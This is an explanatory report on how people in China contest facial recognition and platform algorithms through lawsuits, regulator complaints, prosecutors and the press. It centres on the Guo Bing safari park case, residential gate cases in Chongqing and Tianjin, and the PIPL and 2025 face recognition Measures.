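# Courts and public contestation as checks on AI deployment in non-democratic states

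## How AI can be challenged where voters cannot remove the government

Governments and companies in non-democratic states use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise faces, rank what people see online, set prices and schedule work. People who object to one of these systems cannot vote out the leaders who allow it, but they can sue, complain to a regulator, tip off a prosecutor or talk to a journalist. Most of the evidence comes from disputes in China, which typically concern everyday matters such as entry to a gym or housing compound.

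### A camera at the gate

A property management company in Chongqing, in southwest China, installed a face scanner at the only entrance to a compound after sending residents a notice and receiving no objections. Residents could either register their faces in advance or swipe an identity card while the camera compared their face with the card. An occupant surnamed Li used the card for lack of a better option, then sued, asking the company to delete the data and offer another way in. The company argued that everyone had agreed, because they had all received the notice and nobody had complained.

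郭 (2026), in *小区强制“刷脸”进门，业主将物业告上法庭*, reported for the *Yangtse Evening Post* that a district court rejected this argument. The court held that face data need separate consent, which a person gives for one specific use, and that silence after a notice does not count as consent. It ordered the company to delete Li's face and identity-card data and provide another way for Li to get through the gate. The order covers only Li, and neither side appealed.

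Most people would first complain to the property manager, who may not be much help. 南方都市报's *不看广告回不了家，物业公司何以如此肆意越界* (2026), a newspaper commentary, describes a resident who must choose between a face scan and a phone app that shows an advert before it opens the gate. Her manager picked the system without asking the owners. A few owners cannot dismiss a manager on their own, either. When fourteen tried to do so in one of the cases in 央视网's *最高人民法院发布第二批涉物业纠纷典型案例* (2026), the court held that only a vote of the owners could end the contract. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, sent legal letters to her manager and neighbourhood committee when her Beijing compound planned a face-scan gate. Shen pointed out in *Facial recognition data leaks rampant across China* that she had knowledge and resources that most people lack.

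Complaining to a regulator costs less than going to court. Under Article 17 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), anyone may report unlawful face recognition, and the office that receives the report must tell them the result. Housing departments also take complaints about property managers. 湖南日报's *物业投诉上“湘物业” 使用指南来了* (2026) describes a new online service in Hunan province. A resident files a complaint under a real name, software sends it to the district authority, and the authority passes it to the street office or the company. The company cannot close the file until the authority approves the fix. If the complaint is outside the housing department's remit, as a privacy complaint may well be, the authority returns it and directs the resident to the right office.

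The resident could also take the story to a newspaper. In 2026 a gym member surnamed Zhang complained to a data protection association in Guangdong province that her gym insisted on scanning her face, and the *Southern Metropolis Daily* took up the complaint. 尹 (2026) reports in *无人值守不刷脸难入场？* that the newspaper's researchers called several gyms posing as customers. At Zhang's chain, staff would open the door by hand between 11 a.m. and 9 p.m., but members had to scan their faces to enter at other times. Other chains let members in with a QR code or password at any hour, which weakens the claim that an unstaffed gym needs a face scanner. Individuals can also send tips to prosecutors, who can sue on the public's behalf.

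### Accountability with and without elections

A non-democratic state is one whose voters cannot realistically replace the national leadership at an election. China holds no competitive national elections, and other states hold elections that their rulers run little risk of losing. Some cases are less clear. Opposition parties win seats in Singapore, but one party has governed there since 1959, and Hong Kong is a Chinese territory with its own courts and privacy law. Such places often have legal tools that people associate with democracies. Jia, in *Authoritarian Privacy*, counts more than 130 countries with data privacy laws, of which the monitoring group Freedom House rates about thirty-five "not free" and about forty "partly free".

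A check is a way for people outside the leadership to stop, change or limit an AI deployment. A crackdown that a ministry starts on its own initiative does not count, but officials often act after a public controversy, and it can be hard to tell whether the public or the ministry acted first.

Unlike these channels, elections let voters punish a government for a surveillance programme without proving that it broke a law, and a government that fears them may drop the programme before anyone complains. A resident with a complaint has to find a rule, a person who broke it and an official willing to act. Democracies also have courts and complaint desks, but their voters can vote out a government that ignores them. In China the complaint desk and the leadership both belong to the party-state, meaning the government and the Communist Party that directs it. Scholars call such rule responsive authoritarianism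 when it still adjusts policy to complaints in order to keep support.

### Who hears the complaint in China

Chinese courts work under Party leadership. A Party Group within the Supreme People's Court approves some of the court's policy documents. According to *2025 Year-End Supreme People’s Court Typical Cases*, a post on the specialist blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, the court's president, Zhang Jun, has described a 2025 Party document on trial work as the courts' major political task. Judges also cooperate with the regulators whose decisions they review. Supreme People's Court Monitor (2026) describes a court in the city of Yantai that helps the local market regulator get its penalties right, and cites the administrative law scholar Ma Chao, who finds that such arrangements lack outside oversight. This may matter little when a resident sues a property company, since the leadership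 usually has no stake in who wins, but it matters much more when the defendant is part of the state.

Chinese law handles those two disputes through different kinds of lawsuit. A private lawsuit is a civil case in which an individual sues a company or another private party, as Li did. In an administrative lawsuit, a citizen or company sues a government body over one of its acts. If the police had installed the scanner and refused to delete Li's data, Li would have had to bring an administrative lawsuit.

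Some gates do not fit neatly into either track. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, reported that residential committees in some of the city's compounds required every resident to provide identity and phone numbers and have their face scanned. These committees are neighbourhood bodies that carry out much local administration. A private contractor ran the system, and in one compound the software alerted the police whenever it detected non-residents lingering. A resident there could plausibly blame the committee, the contractor or the police, and a complaint against each would be a different kind of case.

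China's prosecution service, the procuratorate, also supervises other state bodies and can bring public interest litigation, meaning cases on behalf of the public with no named victim. This power began as a pilot in 2015 and became permanent in 2017, and a dedicated law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (刘 and 孙, *新华鲜报丨公益司法保护迎来专门法 守护你我利益*, 2026). Prosecutors filed 4,086 such cases over personal information in the first eleven months of 2025, according to China Daily's *China intensifies crackdown on misuse of personal data* (2026). The new law allows civil suits over the unlawful handling of many people's personal information (新华社, *中华人民共和国检察公益诉讼法*, 2026), but does not include it among the ten fields in which prosecutors may sue a government agency.

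Two regulators matter most for face recognition. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online services, data and AI, and has offices down to district level. In 2026 its office in Chongqing's Bishan district summoned five gyms over how they collected members' facial data. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued the 2025 Measures jointly with the CAC, so the police helped set the limits on a technology they use themselves. Market regulators also step in. South China Morning Post's *Increasing use of facial recognition technology in China faces backlash* reports that Ningbo's market regulator fined three property developers for scanning customers without consent, after a television consumer programme had singled out companies for the same practice.

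Chinese journalists work under Party supervision, and officials can stop a story. Within those limits, newspapers readily investigate companies and sometimes question local government. In June 2026, 第一财经's *壹快评丨持身份证入住仍需刷脸？* (2026) asked whether there is a legal basis for local rules that make guests in short-let flats scan their faces even when they have an identity card. Some outlets also take complaints from the public. On 华声在线's *豪布斯卡物业不履行合同，不顾业主安危*, a page run by a Party newspaper group in Hunan, a Changsha resident complained on 30 June 2026 that a property manager had promised a face-scan gate and never installed it. The street office replied on 3 July. Many people like these gates, which is one reason a challenger cannot count on support from neighbours.

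### How one ruling reaches other courts

Li's judgment binds only Li and the company. The Supreme People's Court can instruct other judges on similar disputes in several ways, some more binding than others.

The strongest instrument of China's Supreme People's Court is the judicial interpretation, a document in which it tells lower courts how to apply a law. China Justice Observer's *Knowing Judicial Interpretation in China* (2020) classes these as binding rules, and judges can cite them in their decisions. A Chongqing court relied on one from 2021, which requires judges to grant an objecting resident's request for a reasonable alternative when a property manager makes face recognition the only way in. China Daily reported that when the Supreme People's Court issued the document, it cited shops with face-scanning cameras that a television programme had exposed that March.

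In September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued its first opinions on AI disputes. Opinions are policy documents that do not bind judges, though China Justice Observer's *Knowing Judicial Documents in China* (2020) calls them highly persuasive. The Supreme People's Court Monitor explains that the court chose this form because a judicial interpretation has to last for years and takes a long time to draft. The drafters consulted lower courts, industry, scholars and government departments, but not the general public. They left out questions they could not agree on, such as whether anyone can hold copyright in AI-generated content.

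Courts and procuratorates also publish model cases, which are decided cases meant as examples for others to follow. "Guiding cases" rank highest and are binding in practice. Next are the "reference cases" in the People's Court Case Database, which held 5,216 of them in December 2025 and added Li's case in September 2026. Batches of "typical cases", such as the property disputes with the fourteen owners, carry less weight and mostly signal policy. Officials select and edit all of these cases, so they serve partly as instructions. Zhang Jun likes the format because it is quicker than drafting rules.

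### What the systems decide

Face recognition software turns an image of a face into a string of numbers and measures how close it is to strings already on file. One-to-one recognition checks a face against one stored record. Li's identity card worked this way, since the card identified which record to check. One-to-many recognition searches a database to find out whose face it is. A gate that opens to a face alone has to do this, although its database may hold only a few hundred residents. A police camera that searches a city's population uses the same method, with far greater consequences. Each face added to the database also adds a chance of a false match.

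Article 10 of the 2025 Measures forbids making face recognition the only means of "identity verification" where another method would do, and Article 19 defines that term as one-to-one comparison. Read literally, the ban does not cover a camera that searches a crowd. Article 13 permits cameras in public places where public security requires them.

A platform algorithm is software that an online company uses to make decisions about its users and workers. It may rank the videos or shops a person sees, set the price a particular customer pays, or fix the time a courier has to deliver a meal. In 2020 the magazine *Renwu* caused outrage with an exposé of delivery algorithms that pushed couriers to drive dangerously (TechNode, *Face recognition is creeping Chinese netizens out*, 2020). The 2026 opinions on AI disputes cover algorithmic price discrimination (Lv, *China's Top Court Issues First AI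 Judicial Ruling Guidance*, 2026). Such practices are harder to challenge than the camera Li could see at the gate, because a customer who pays more than a neighbour for the same hotel room may never find out.

### Five things a challenge can achieve

Success can mean very different things, and the same gate serves to tell most of them apart.

1. A remedy for one person. Li gets another way in, and the company deletes Li's data.
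2. A changed practice for all users. The company fits a card reader that every resident may use, whether or not they complained.
3. A general rule for a sector. The 2021 judicial interpretation gives the same claim to residents of every compound in the country.
4. A limit on a state agency's own use. Jia describes a national legislative office that declared local regulations unlawful because they let traffic police search drivers' phones. No AI was involved, but a limit on police face searches would be a result of the same kind.
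5. Withdrawal of a system. The company takes the scanner down, and nobody's face opens the gate.

The list runs roughly from narrow to wide, but it is not a strict ranking, because a general rule that nobody enforces may change less than one manager installing a new card reader.

Winning a case therefore does not necessarily constrain the technology. The scanner in Li's case can keep working for everyone who has not objected, because the wrong was the missing consent and the remedy repaired that for one person, so the next resident has to start again. A case can also have effects beyond its judgment. Guo Bing, a legal scholar who sued a Hangzhou wildlife park over compulsory face scans, won deletion of his face data and token compensation. He told Jiemian's *Not smiling for the camera* that local legislators had become aware of how sensitive such data are, and in 2020 Hangzhou's legislature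 considered a ban on compulsory collection by housing compounds.

Yet compulsory face scans persisted even in parks in the summer of 2026, when the 2021 interpretation and the 2025 Measures were both in force. *哪些景区还在强制刷脸？* (林, 2026) reports the results of a test of annual passes at 20 popular Chinese attractions by researchers at the *Southern Metropolis Daily*. Some parks, including Shanghai Disneyland and Universal Beijing, offered pass holders a choice of ways in, but several offered none. At four others, the online rules allowed entry with an identity card, but customer service staff insisted on a face scan. Staff at the China Dinosaur Park suggested that visitors who did not want to scan their faces buy single tickets. The test shows that some operators were still refusing the choice Guo had gone to court for, years after he won. It cannot show how common the practice is nationwide,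 because the researchers chose well-known parks and relied partly on what staff told them.

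## What Chinese privacy law forbids, and whom it binds

Four sets of rules applied to the parks that still required face scans in 2026: the Civil Code, the general data privacy statute, a judicial interpretation on facial recognition, and measures from the internet regulator and the police ministry. A private business would struggle to defend a compulsory face scan under these rules. A state agency could defend one more easily, because the rules often exempt it from obtaining consent and mostly leave it to the agency's own superiors to correct violations.

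### The Civil Code

The *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020), the main statute on relations between private parties, protects personal information, including biometric information. Anyone who processes such information must disclose the purpose, method and scope, and must get the person's consent unless a law or an administrative regulation (a rule from the State Council, China's cabinet) provides otherwise. People can demand deletion if a company breaks these rules, and can ask a court to stop an infringement early if they show that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

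The Code exempts reasonable acts that protect the public interest, and it offers little protection against the state. Article 1039 requires state organs (government bodies such as ministries and police forces) to keep personal information confidential, but it does not limit how much they collect. Article 1020 lets them take and use a person's image without consent as far as their lawful duties require.

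### The Personal Information Protection Law

The *Personal Information Protection Law of China* (2021), or PIPL, goes much further. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes laws between the full Congress's yearly sessions, adopted it, and it took effect in November 2021. It covers any organisation or individual, including state organs, that decides for itself why and how to use personal information.

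The PIPL allows an operator to process personal information with the person's consent or on other grounds, such as a contract with the person, a statutory duty, a public health emergency or reporting in the public interest. Faces count as "sensitive" information, so an operator also needs a specific purpose, a real necessity and strict protection. Article 29 requires separate consent for sensitive information, but Article 13 lifts the need for consent where another ground applies, and the regulator's later rules require separate consent only where the operator relies on consent. Police who have another ground therefore do not need to ask everyone they film. Many disputes depend on whether the operator has such a ground.

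Under Article 26, operators may install cameras and identification equipment in public places only where public security requires it, and must put up prominent signs. They may not use the images for anything else without each person's separate consent. Article 16 bars a business from turning away customers who refuse consent, unless it needs the data to provide the service.

Article 24 covers automated decisions, meaning decisions that software makes by analysing a person's behaviour, finances or other characteristics. Companies must make them transparently and fairly, and may not use them to charge customers unreasonably different prices. They must offer either a version of their marketing and recommendations that does not depend on a person's characteristics or an easy way to refuse the marketing and recommendations. When a decision could significantly affect someone, that person can ask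 for an explanation and refuse to let software alone decide.

If a company refuses a person's request, that person can sue under Article 50. A company that has infringed someone's rights owes damages unless it can prove that it was not at fault. This reverses the usual burden of proof, which helps customers who cannot inspect the company's database. Where many people are affected, a procuratorate, certain consumer organisations or a body that the CAC designates may sue.

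Regulators can order a company to correct a violation, issue a warning and confiscate illegal gains. If the company refuses to make the correction, they can fine it up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases, departments at provincial level or above can fine it up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover, and can suspend its business.

### The 2021 judicial interpretation

The Supreme People's Court published its *Provisions on Several Issues Concerning the Application of Law* (2021) about three weeks before the legislature adopted the PIPL. According to the law firm Garrigues' *China's Supreme People's Court sets rules for facial recognition technology*, the court was guiding judges on rules scattered across the Civil Code and the statutes on cybersecurity, consumers and e-commerce. The Provisions do not apply to processing before 1 August 2021.

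The Chinese Supreme Court's rules on face recognition treat its unlawful use in hotels, shopping malls, banks, stations, airports and stadiums as an infringement of personal rights. According to CMS's *Chinese Supreme Court issues interpretation enhancing face information protection in civil cases* (2021), a company cannot rely on a person's consent if it made an unnecessary face scan a condition of service, bundled the scan with other permissions, or forced the person to agree in some other way. Courts can also strike out standard contract terms that grant unlimited, irrevocable or freely transferable rights over a person's face information.

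According to Garrigues, the company must prove that it followed the law or had an exemption. A successful claimant can recover the reasonable costs of gathering evidence and hiring a lawyer, which matters because a face scan rarely causes a financial loss large enough to justify a lawsuit.

China's top court ruled that facial recognition without consent is illegal, with some wide exceptions. China Justice Observer's *SPC Imposes Stricter Limits on Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) lists public health emergencies, emergencies that threaten life or property, safeguarding public security, news reporting in the public interest, and reasonable processing within what the person agreed to. The usual short version, as in Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Facial Recognition Without Consent Is Illegal* (2021), omits these exceptions.

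The Provisions also apply only to civil disputes between parties of equal status, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC Issues New Rules for Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021). That includes a resident's dispute with a property company but not one with a police force using its legal powers, so someone who objects to a police camera has to seek a remedy under other law.

### The 2025 Measures

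The joint Measures on facial recognition from the Cyberspace Administration of China and the police ministry took effect on 1 June 2025. Article 4 requires an operator to have a specific purpose and sufficient necessity, and to choose the method that least affects people's rights. Before it starts, the operator must carry out a written impact assessment, and it must keep the report for at least three years. It must also tell people why it needs their face data. That data must stay on the device that collected it unless the person separately consents or a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise.

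Article 10 bans face scans as the only means of verification and requires a reasonable and convenient alternative for anyone who refuses the scan. Article 12 forbids operators from misleading or pressuring people into accepting a scan by citing better service. These rules seem to cover the dinosaur park whose staff told reluctant visitors to buy single tickets.

Article 10, however, defers to other "national regulations" on face verification. Elsewhere, the Measures defer only to "laws or administrative regulations", which come from the legislature and the State Council respectively. The broader wording in Article 10 may also cover rules from a single ministry, which could then make face scans compulsory in its own field.

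An operator that stores the faces of 100,000 people has 30 working days to file with the provincial cyberspace office. Very few housing compounds would reach that threshold on their own. The filing must include the operator's purpose, the number of faces, its operating procedures and its impact assessment. Filing is a registration, not a licence, and the Measures do not require the office to publish what it receives, so residents cannot look up who holds a large collection. The CAC's Shanghai office issued detailed filing instructions in mid-2025, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025).

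The right to complain about unlawful face recognition mirrors one that the PIPL already gave for personal information in general. The office that receives a complaint must act "promptly", but the Measures set no deadline and do not require it to order any particular remedy. Article 18 leaves penalties to other laws.

Article 2 of the Measures exempts face processing for research and algorithm training within mainland China. The exemption removes only the Measures' specific duties on storage, alternatives and filing. A company that trains software on customers' faces still needs a legal ground under the PIPL, because a ministry-level rule cannot override a statute. In their introduction to the English text, the translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describe the exemption as a loophole that apparently allows unrestricted use, which probably overstates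 its effect.

### What the regulators loosened

The CAC had published a draft in August 2023 and invited comments for a month. The draft was stricter than the final text in several places.

Akin Gump's *Cyberspace Administration Publishes Draft Policy on Facial Recognition* (2023) describes the draft's preference for non-biometric methods that could achieve the same purpose as facial recognition. A gym that could manage with membership cards would have had to favour them over face scans. Under the final text, the gym can keep its face scanner as long as it also accepts cards.

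The draft set the filing threshold at 10,000 people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on draft Regulations for the use of facial recognition technology*. The threshold later rose tenfold, to 100,000.

A draft rule on identifying people from a distance without their noticing disappeared altogether. According to a 2023 article on Nanhai Today, a local news site in Guangdong province, the draft allowed this in public and business places only where national security, public security or an emergency made it necessary, and only at the request of the individual or someone with an interest in the matter. Read literally, the second condition would have ruled out continuous scanning of a crowd, since nobody would have requested it. The draft exempted some bodies, according to an AFP report in VnExpress, *China drafts rules for using facial recognition data* (2023), and it is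 unclear whether the police would have had to comply.

The draft also barred using face recognition to analyse a person's race, ethnicity, religion, health or social class, according to *China Restricts Face Recognition*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ban had exceptions, including one for national security, so it would have restricted companies more than the security services. The final text omits the ban, although the PIPL's necessity test still applies to such analysis.

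The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *China* (2025), interprets the changes as an effort to avoid restricting the technology too much while still protecting face data. Another firm, Bird & Bird, notes in *What You Need to Know When Using Facial Recognition Technology in China* (2025) that the regulators also redefined the scope of the rules. The police ministry joined the CAC as co-author of the final version. That might explain why the final version omits the limit on remote identification, but neither body has said who wanted it removed.

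### One camera, four operators

Under Chinese privacy law, the rules for a camera that photographs everyone who walks past and compares each face with a stored collection depend heavily on who runs it.

| Who runs the camera | Whose consent the operator needs | Who can sue | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop | Each customer's, separately | The customer, in a private lawsuit; a procuratorate or consumer organisation if the shop harms many people | The CAC's local office, the police or the market regulator |
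| A property manager | Each resident's, separately | The resident, in a private lawsuit; a procuratorate or consumer organisation if the manager harms many people | The CAC's local office or the police |
| A railway station | Nobody's where a law or administrative regulation requires the scan; otherwise usually each passenger's | The passenger, in a private or an administrative lawsuit, depending on the role the station was playing | Regulators, with fines if the station acted as a business; a higher body or a regulator, with an order to correct, if it acted as a public authority |
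| The police | Nobody's, if they stay within their legal powers | The person whose face they processed, in an administrative lawsuit over a particular act | A higher state body or a regulator, with an order to correct and discipline for officials |

The shop's position is weakest if it wants to recognise returning customers, because Article 26 of the PIPL requires separate consent for any use other than public security, and a sign at the door is not enough. The shop could argue that the camera is there for security. The Nanhai Today article mentions supermarkets whose cameras tagged some shoppers as suspected thieves and raised an alarm when they came back. Neither the PIPL nor the Measures defines public security, so a court would have to decide whether catching shoplifters qualifies. A more basic problem for customers is that a camera that recognises faces looks much like one that only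 records.

At a housing compound, the resident at least knows about the camera. Li's case showed that the manager cannot treat silence after a notice as consent. According to 郭's report of the case, convenience and lower costs do not justify seeking collective agreement instead of each resident's consent. For a child under 14, the manager needs a parent's consent and must have special rules for handling the data. Read literally, the Measures' ban on compulsory scans covers one-to-one checks, but this wording is less of a problem here because residents can also rely on the court's 2021 Provisions. The published summaries of the Provisions describe a right to another way to enter without limiting it to one-to-one checks.

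A railway station may have a legal duty to check passengers' identities, but that duty does not necessarily require a face scan, so a passenger could still ask for a manual check unless a national rule prescribes the scan. If the station is exercising a public power granted by a law or regulation, Article 37 of the PIPL puts it under the same rules as a state organ. If it uses the same camera to study which shops passengers visit, it is acting as a business and needs their consent. A passenger who wants to sue would first have to work out in which capacity the station was acting.

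The police do not need consent to process personal information for their statutory duties. Article 34 of the PIPL requires them to stay within the powers and procedures set out in laws and administrative regulations and to collect no more than the duty requires. They should also notify people, unless the law demands confidentiality or notice would hinder their work. Article 26 requires signs for cameras. An outsider would find it hard to show that the police had exceeded these limits, because the person they searched for usually does not know the purpose of the search.

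### When a state agency breaks the rules

A company that breaks the PIPL faces fines under Article 66. State organs are covered by Article 68 instead. Under that article, a higher-level body, or one of the departments responsible for protecting personal information, orders the organ to correct the problem and disciplines the officials directly responsible. The article does not provide for fining the organ and gives no role to the person whose data it misused. The police are one of the departments that enforce these rules, so in many cases a more senior police office would order the correction.

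The PIPL leaves courts some role. Its general provisions apply to state organs wherever it has no special rule for them, and none of the special rules removes the right to sue in Article 50. If the police refuse someone's request to correct or delete a face record, that person therefore has a good textual argument for going to court. The argument is weaker for a request to see the record, because Article 45 lets a state organ refuse access in the same situations in which it need not notify people.

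Article 50 allows these lawsuits "in accordance with the law", which means an administrative lawsuit when the dispute is with an agency using its powers. China's Administrative Litigation Law lets judges review what an agency did to a particular person. They cannot hear a direct challenge to a regulation or other generally binding order, or review steps the police take under the Criminal Procedure Law in a criminal investigation. A judge could decide whether the police had legal authority to keep a person's facial data after a routine check, but not whether the city should have the cameras. The judge might also have to dismiss the case if the police had used the data to look for a suspect.

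It is less clear whether a claimant could win damages. Article 69 makes a "personal information processor" pay for harm unless it proves it was not at fault, and the term's definition does not exclude state organs. But China has a separate State Compensation Law for harm that officials cause, and the PIPL does not settle which law applies. Of the five outcomes, the PIPL can support a remedy for one person against a state agency, but a general limit on the agency's own use would have to come from inside the party-state.

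### Enforcement since June 2025

Biometric Update's *China's supreme court releases facial recognition violation cases in crackdown* reports that the Supreme People's Court published a set of cases on facial data soon after the Measures took effect, to encourage judges to keep acting against violations. Regulators in Chongqing were already running a campaign. MLex's *Illegal facial data collection results in fine for business* (2025) describes a property firm in the city's Dadukou district that had collected facial data for marketing. The firm received a warning, an order to correct the problem and a fine of 10,000 yuan (about $1,390), one percent of the maximum for ordinary violations under the PIPL.

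A larger case from the same city became public on 15 September 2026. The CAC posted a notice on its WeChat account describing ten enforcement cases, one of them about face data, and the state news agency Xinhua reprinted it. A Chongqing real estate company had installed more than ten cameras on its premises and stored over 5,000 records of customers' faces, which it used to identify customers and match them with estate agents for marketing. It did not properly explain this to customers or obtain their separate consent. The local cyberspace office ordered a correction, issued a warning and fined the company.

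The CAC did not name the company, give the size of the fine or say when the cameras were in use. It cited the PIPL and the State Council's regulations on network data, but not the 2025 Measures, so the case is poor evidence that the Measures have changed anything. It is also unclear which provision supported the fine. Under the PIPL, an ordinary violation leads to a fine only if the company refuses to correct it, and only provincial or national regulators can impose fines for serious ones.

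HexCode (2026), in *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases*, a newsletter on Chinese data law, calls it the first public case the writer had seen that directly involves Article 26. The CAC did not cite that article, so this is the writer's reading, though a sensible one given the facts. HexCode expects the case to worry property developers, retailers and luxury brands, some of which use customers' faces to work out which agent or advert brought them in, a practice called "channel attribution".

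Two days later the police ministry published ten cases of its own, one of which resembles the disputes over park tickets. 凤凰网's *短信被利用、人脸信息乱采……公安部公布网络安全行政执法10起典型案例* (2026) describes an amusement park in Gansu province whose lockers and entrance gates worked only by facial recognition. The police found that the park had not informed visitors, had no specific purpose or sufficient necessity for collecting their face data, and had not secured the data. They punished the park and watched it destroy the data. The ministry did not say whether visitors can now enter without a face scan.

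The ministry also reported 38,000 administrative cases during its 2026 campaign against organisations that neglected network security, data security or personal information. It gave no separate figure for face recognition. Most of the published cases in both lists concern leaks, weak passwords and hacked servers. They include a hospital in Henan province that left its patients' data exposed and a credit centre in the city of Nanchang where criminals used the text-message system to send gambling messages. Organisations with a public function can therefore be punished for poor security. Neither list includes a case about a government body that used face recognition without good reason.

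The two face recognition cases also don't show that complaints led to enforcement. The CAC attributed the Chongqing case to its own checks, and the police found the Gansu park case during a special inspection. A customer may have tipped them off, but neither authority mentioned a tip. The public's influence on the rules themselves is easier to see. Biometric Update's *China toughens rules on private FRT while consolidating Beijing's digital rule* reports that public complaints drove the 2025 crackdown on commercial face recognition, while the government kept tightening its own control of the internet.

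## Private lawsuits over facial recognition

Lawsuits are easier to trace than complaints to regulators because judgments record what the plaintiff objected to, asked for and received. In the best-documented Chinese cases, people who sued over face scans had their data deleted, but the courts left the scanners in place for everyone else.

### Guo Bing and the safari park

In April 2019 Guo Bing, the Hangzhou legal scholar, paid 1,360 yuan for a two-person annual pass to Hangzhou Safari Park. He and his wife gave the park their names, identity numbers, fingerprints and photographs, and agreed to enter by fingerprint. Lao Dongyan, the law professor who opposed a face-scan gate at her residential compound in Beijing, describes what followed in *“人脸识别第一案”判决的法理分析* (2022), an article in *Global Law Review*. In July the park texted pass holders about activating face recognition. In October it shut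 down the fingerprint gates and told them that anyone who had not registered their face could not enter in the normal way.

Guo went to the park to see for himself. He told Sixth Tone that staff were scanning visitors' faces with their phones (*A Professor, a Zoo, and the Future of Facial Recognition in China*). According to *Focus tightens on facial recognition* (Cao, 2021), he asked who had authorised the system and got no clear answer. The park refused his request for a refund. Guo had hoped that prosecutors would take up the matter, but a friend in a prosecutor's office told him that they would need a firmer legal basis.

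On 28 October 2019 he sued the park in a district court in Hangzhou. He asked the court to declare void the park's rules requiring fingerprints and face scans, order his data deleted in front of a third party, and award him compensation. He also accused the park of fraud. In *China’s first facial-recognition lawsuit comes to an end with new ruling*, Shen quotes him as saying he wanted to fight the abuse of facial recognition and was not after the money.

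The park made a partial concession almost immediately. In early November, a staff member said visitors could now choose between fingerprints and face recognition, according to China Daily's *Park alters entry rules following facial recognition tech lawsuit* (2019).

The district court ruled on 20 November 2020, after calling in experts to discuss the right to deletion. It held that the park had broken its contract by changing its entry method partway through the year. It ordered the park to delete Guo's facial data, including his photograph, and to pay him 678 yuan for the lost value of the pass and 360 yuan for travel, a total of 1,038 yuan (about $158). The judges rejected the fraud claim, did not order a refund of the pass, and refused to declare the park's rules void.

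Both sides appealed. On 9 April 2021 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment and ordered the park to delete Guo's fingerprints as well. China Justice Observer's *China's First Facial Recognition Case* (2021) explains that the park had stopped using fingerprint entry, so it no longer had grounds to keep the prints.

Guo told CGTN (2021), the state broadcaster's international channel, that he would apply for a retrial, though he expected it to be difficult. A retrial reopens a final judgment and requires a court's approval. He applied to the Zhejiang High People's Court in early May 2021. Lao reports that the court turned him down, so the April judgment stands.

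### The question the judges avoided

Guo wanted a court to decide whether a business may make a face scan a condition of entry. Chinese law at the time required businesses to collect personal information only with consent and in a "lawful, justified and necessary" way. If Guo had agreed to face entry, the judges would have had to decide whether the agreement met that standard.

The courts found that Guo had not agreed to the new terms. According to China Justice Observer's *Guo Bing v Hangzhou Wildlife World*, the first judgment treated the notice at the park and the text messages as an attempt to change the contract. Guo had rejected the change, so the new terms never became part of his contract. The park was therefore liable for breach, and Guo won 1,038 yuan. But because the new terms had no legal effect on him, the courts concluded that he had no direct legal interest in having them struck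 down, and he did not get the ruling he had sued for.

Guo thought the finding was wrong. He told Sixth Tone that he and the park both accepted that he had agreed to enter by face scan, and that only the court denied it. Insisting on this makes sense as a legal strategy, even for a privacy campaigner, because a judge can strike down an unfair term only if the term exists. Striking it down would have cast doubt on the same term in every other pass holder's contract.

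According to China Justice Observer, the district court accepted that collecting fingerprints and facial features to speed up entry was lawful, justified and necessary. The park's mistake was to take Guo's photograph for one purpose and then try to use it for another. Lao objects that such a loose test would allow almost any scanner, since nearly all of them shorten queues. She points out that staff could have checked identity cards instead.

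She also criticises the courts for holding that Guo still had a choice because he could buy single tickets. These cost 220 yuan each, so a couple would have spent more than the price of the annual pass by their fourth visit.

Lao thinks the judges avoided the hard questions in a case they could have used to develop the law, and ended up siding with industry. Guo similarly thinks the court was wary of ruling on the main question because the ruling would have affected many businesses. Both were campaigning against compulsory face scans. A simpler explanation is that judges in contract disputes often decide no more than they need to, and in November 2020 neither the Civil Code nor the PIPL was in force. Lao counters that the Cybersecurity Law and the consumer protection law already gave the judges a sufficient legal basis.

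People soon credited the judgment with more than it decided. Shen notes that state media told them they could now "bravely say no to facial recognition". A comment in the Shanghai newspaper *Xinmin Evening News* (2020) had described the first ruling more accurately, pointing out that the court had solved one man's problem without deciding whether compulsory face scans were lawful.

### Residents against property managers

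Since August 2021, the Supreme People's Court's Provisions have given residents of housing compounds a more specific right to enter without facial recognition. A case from the northern city of Tianjin shows how much difference this right made.

A man surnamed Gu lived in a crowded residential complex whose manager had used face-scan gates since February 2020. He let the manager record his face when he moved in, then objected several times to having no other way to enter. The manager said the owners' committee had approved the system. Gu sued for deletion of his facial data, written proof of the deletion, another way in, and his lawyer's fees.

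He lost at first in the district court, which asked whether he could prove that the manager had leaked, altered, lost or misused his data, though he had never alleged this. The court also accepted that the complex needed face scans to control Covid-19 because so many people lived there.

The Tianjin First Intermediate People's Court overturned that decision on 18 May 2022. The appeal judges classed the dispute as one about the protection of personal information and did not ask for evidence of a leak. They held that Gu could object even though he had agreed when he moved in, and that the committee's approval was no defence. The manager also produced no evidence that any pandemic rule required the scans. The court gave it five days to delete Gu's face data, provide another way in and pay his lawyer's fees of 6,200 yuan.

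The same judges found nothing unlawful in the gate itself. In their view, the manager had introduced it with residents' consent, and it had made the complex safer and helped during the pandemic. The judgment therefore did not help Gu's neighbours unless they objected too.

Li, who sued over the gate in Chongqing, won the same two orders from the Yuzhong District People's Court. Gu had once agreed to the scan and Li had only put up with it, but the result was the same. Li was an occupant, and the judgment does not depend on owning the flat, which matters to tenants with no vote on how the compound is run. Together the two cases suggest that a resident now only has to show that the manager scans faces, that there is no other way in, and that they object.

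Checking that the data has been deleted is harder. Guo asked for a third party to witness the deletion and Gu asked for a written certificate, but neither got what they asked for. The Tianjin judgment states that the manager will owe double interest if it pays the 6,200 yuan late, but mentions no penalty for deleting the data late. Lao argues that a right to deletion means little if the company alone decides how to carry it out.

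### What it costs to sue

Court fees in China can be low. Gu's were 25 yuan for the trial and 50 yuan for the appeal, but his lawyer cost 6,200 yuan, about six times what Guo won in compensation.

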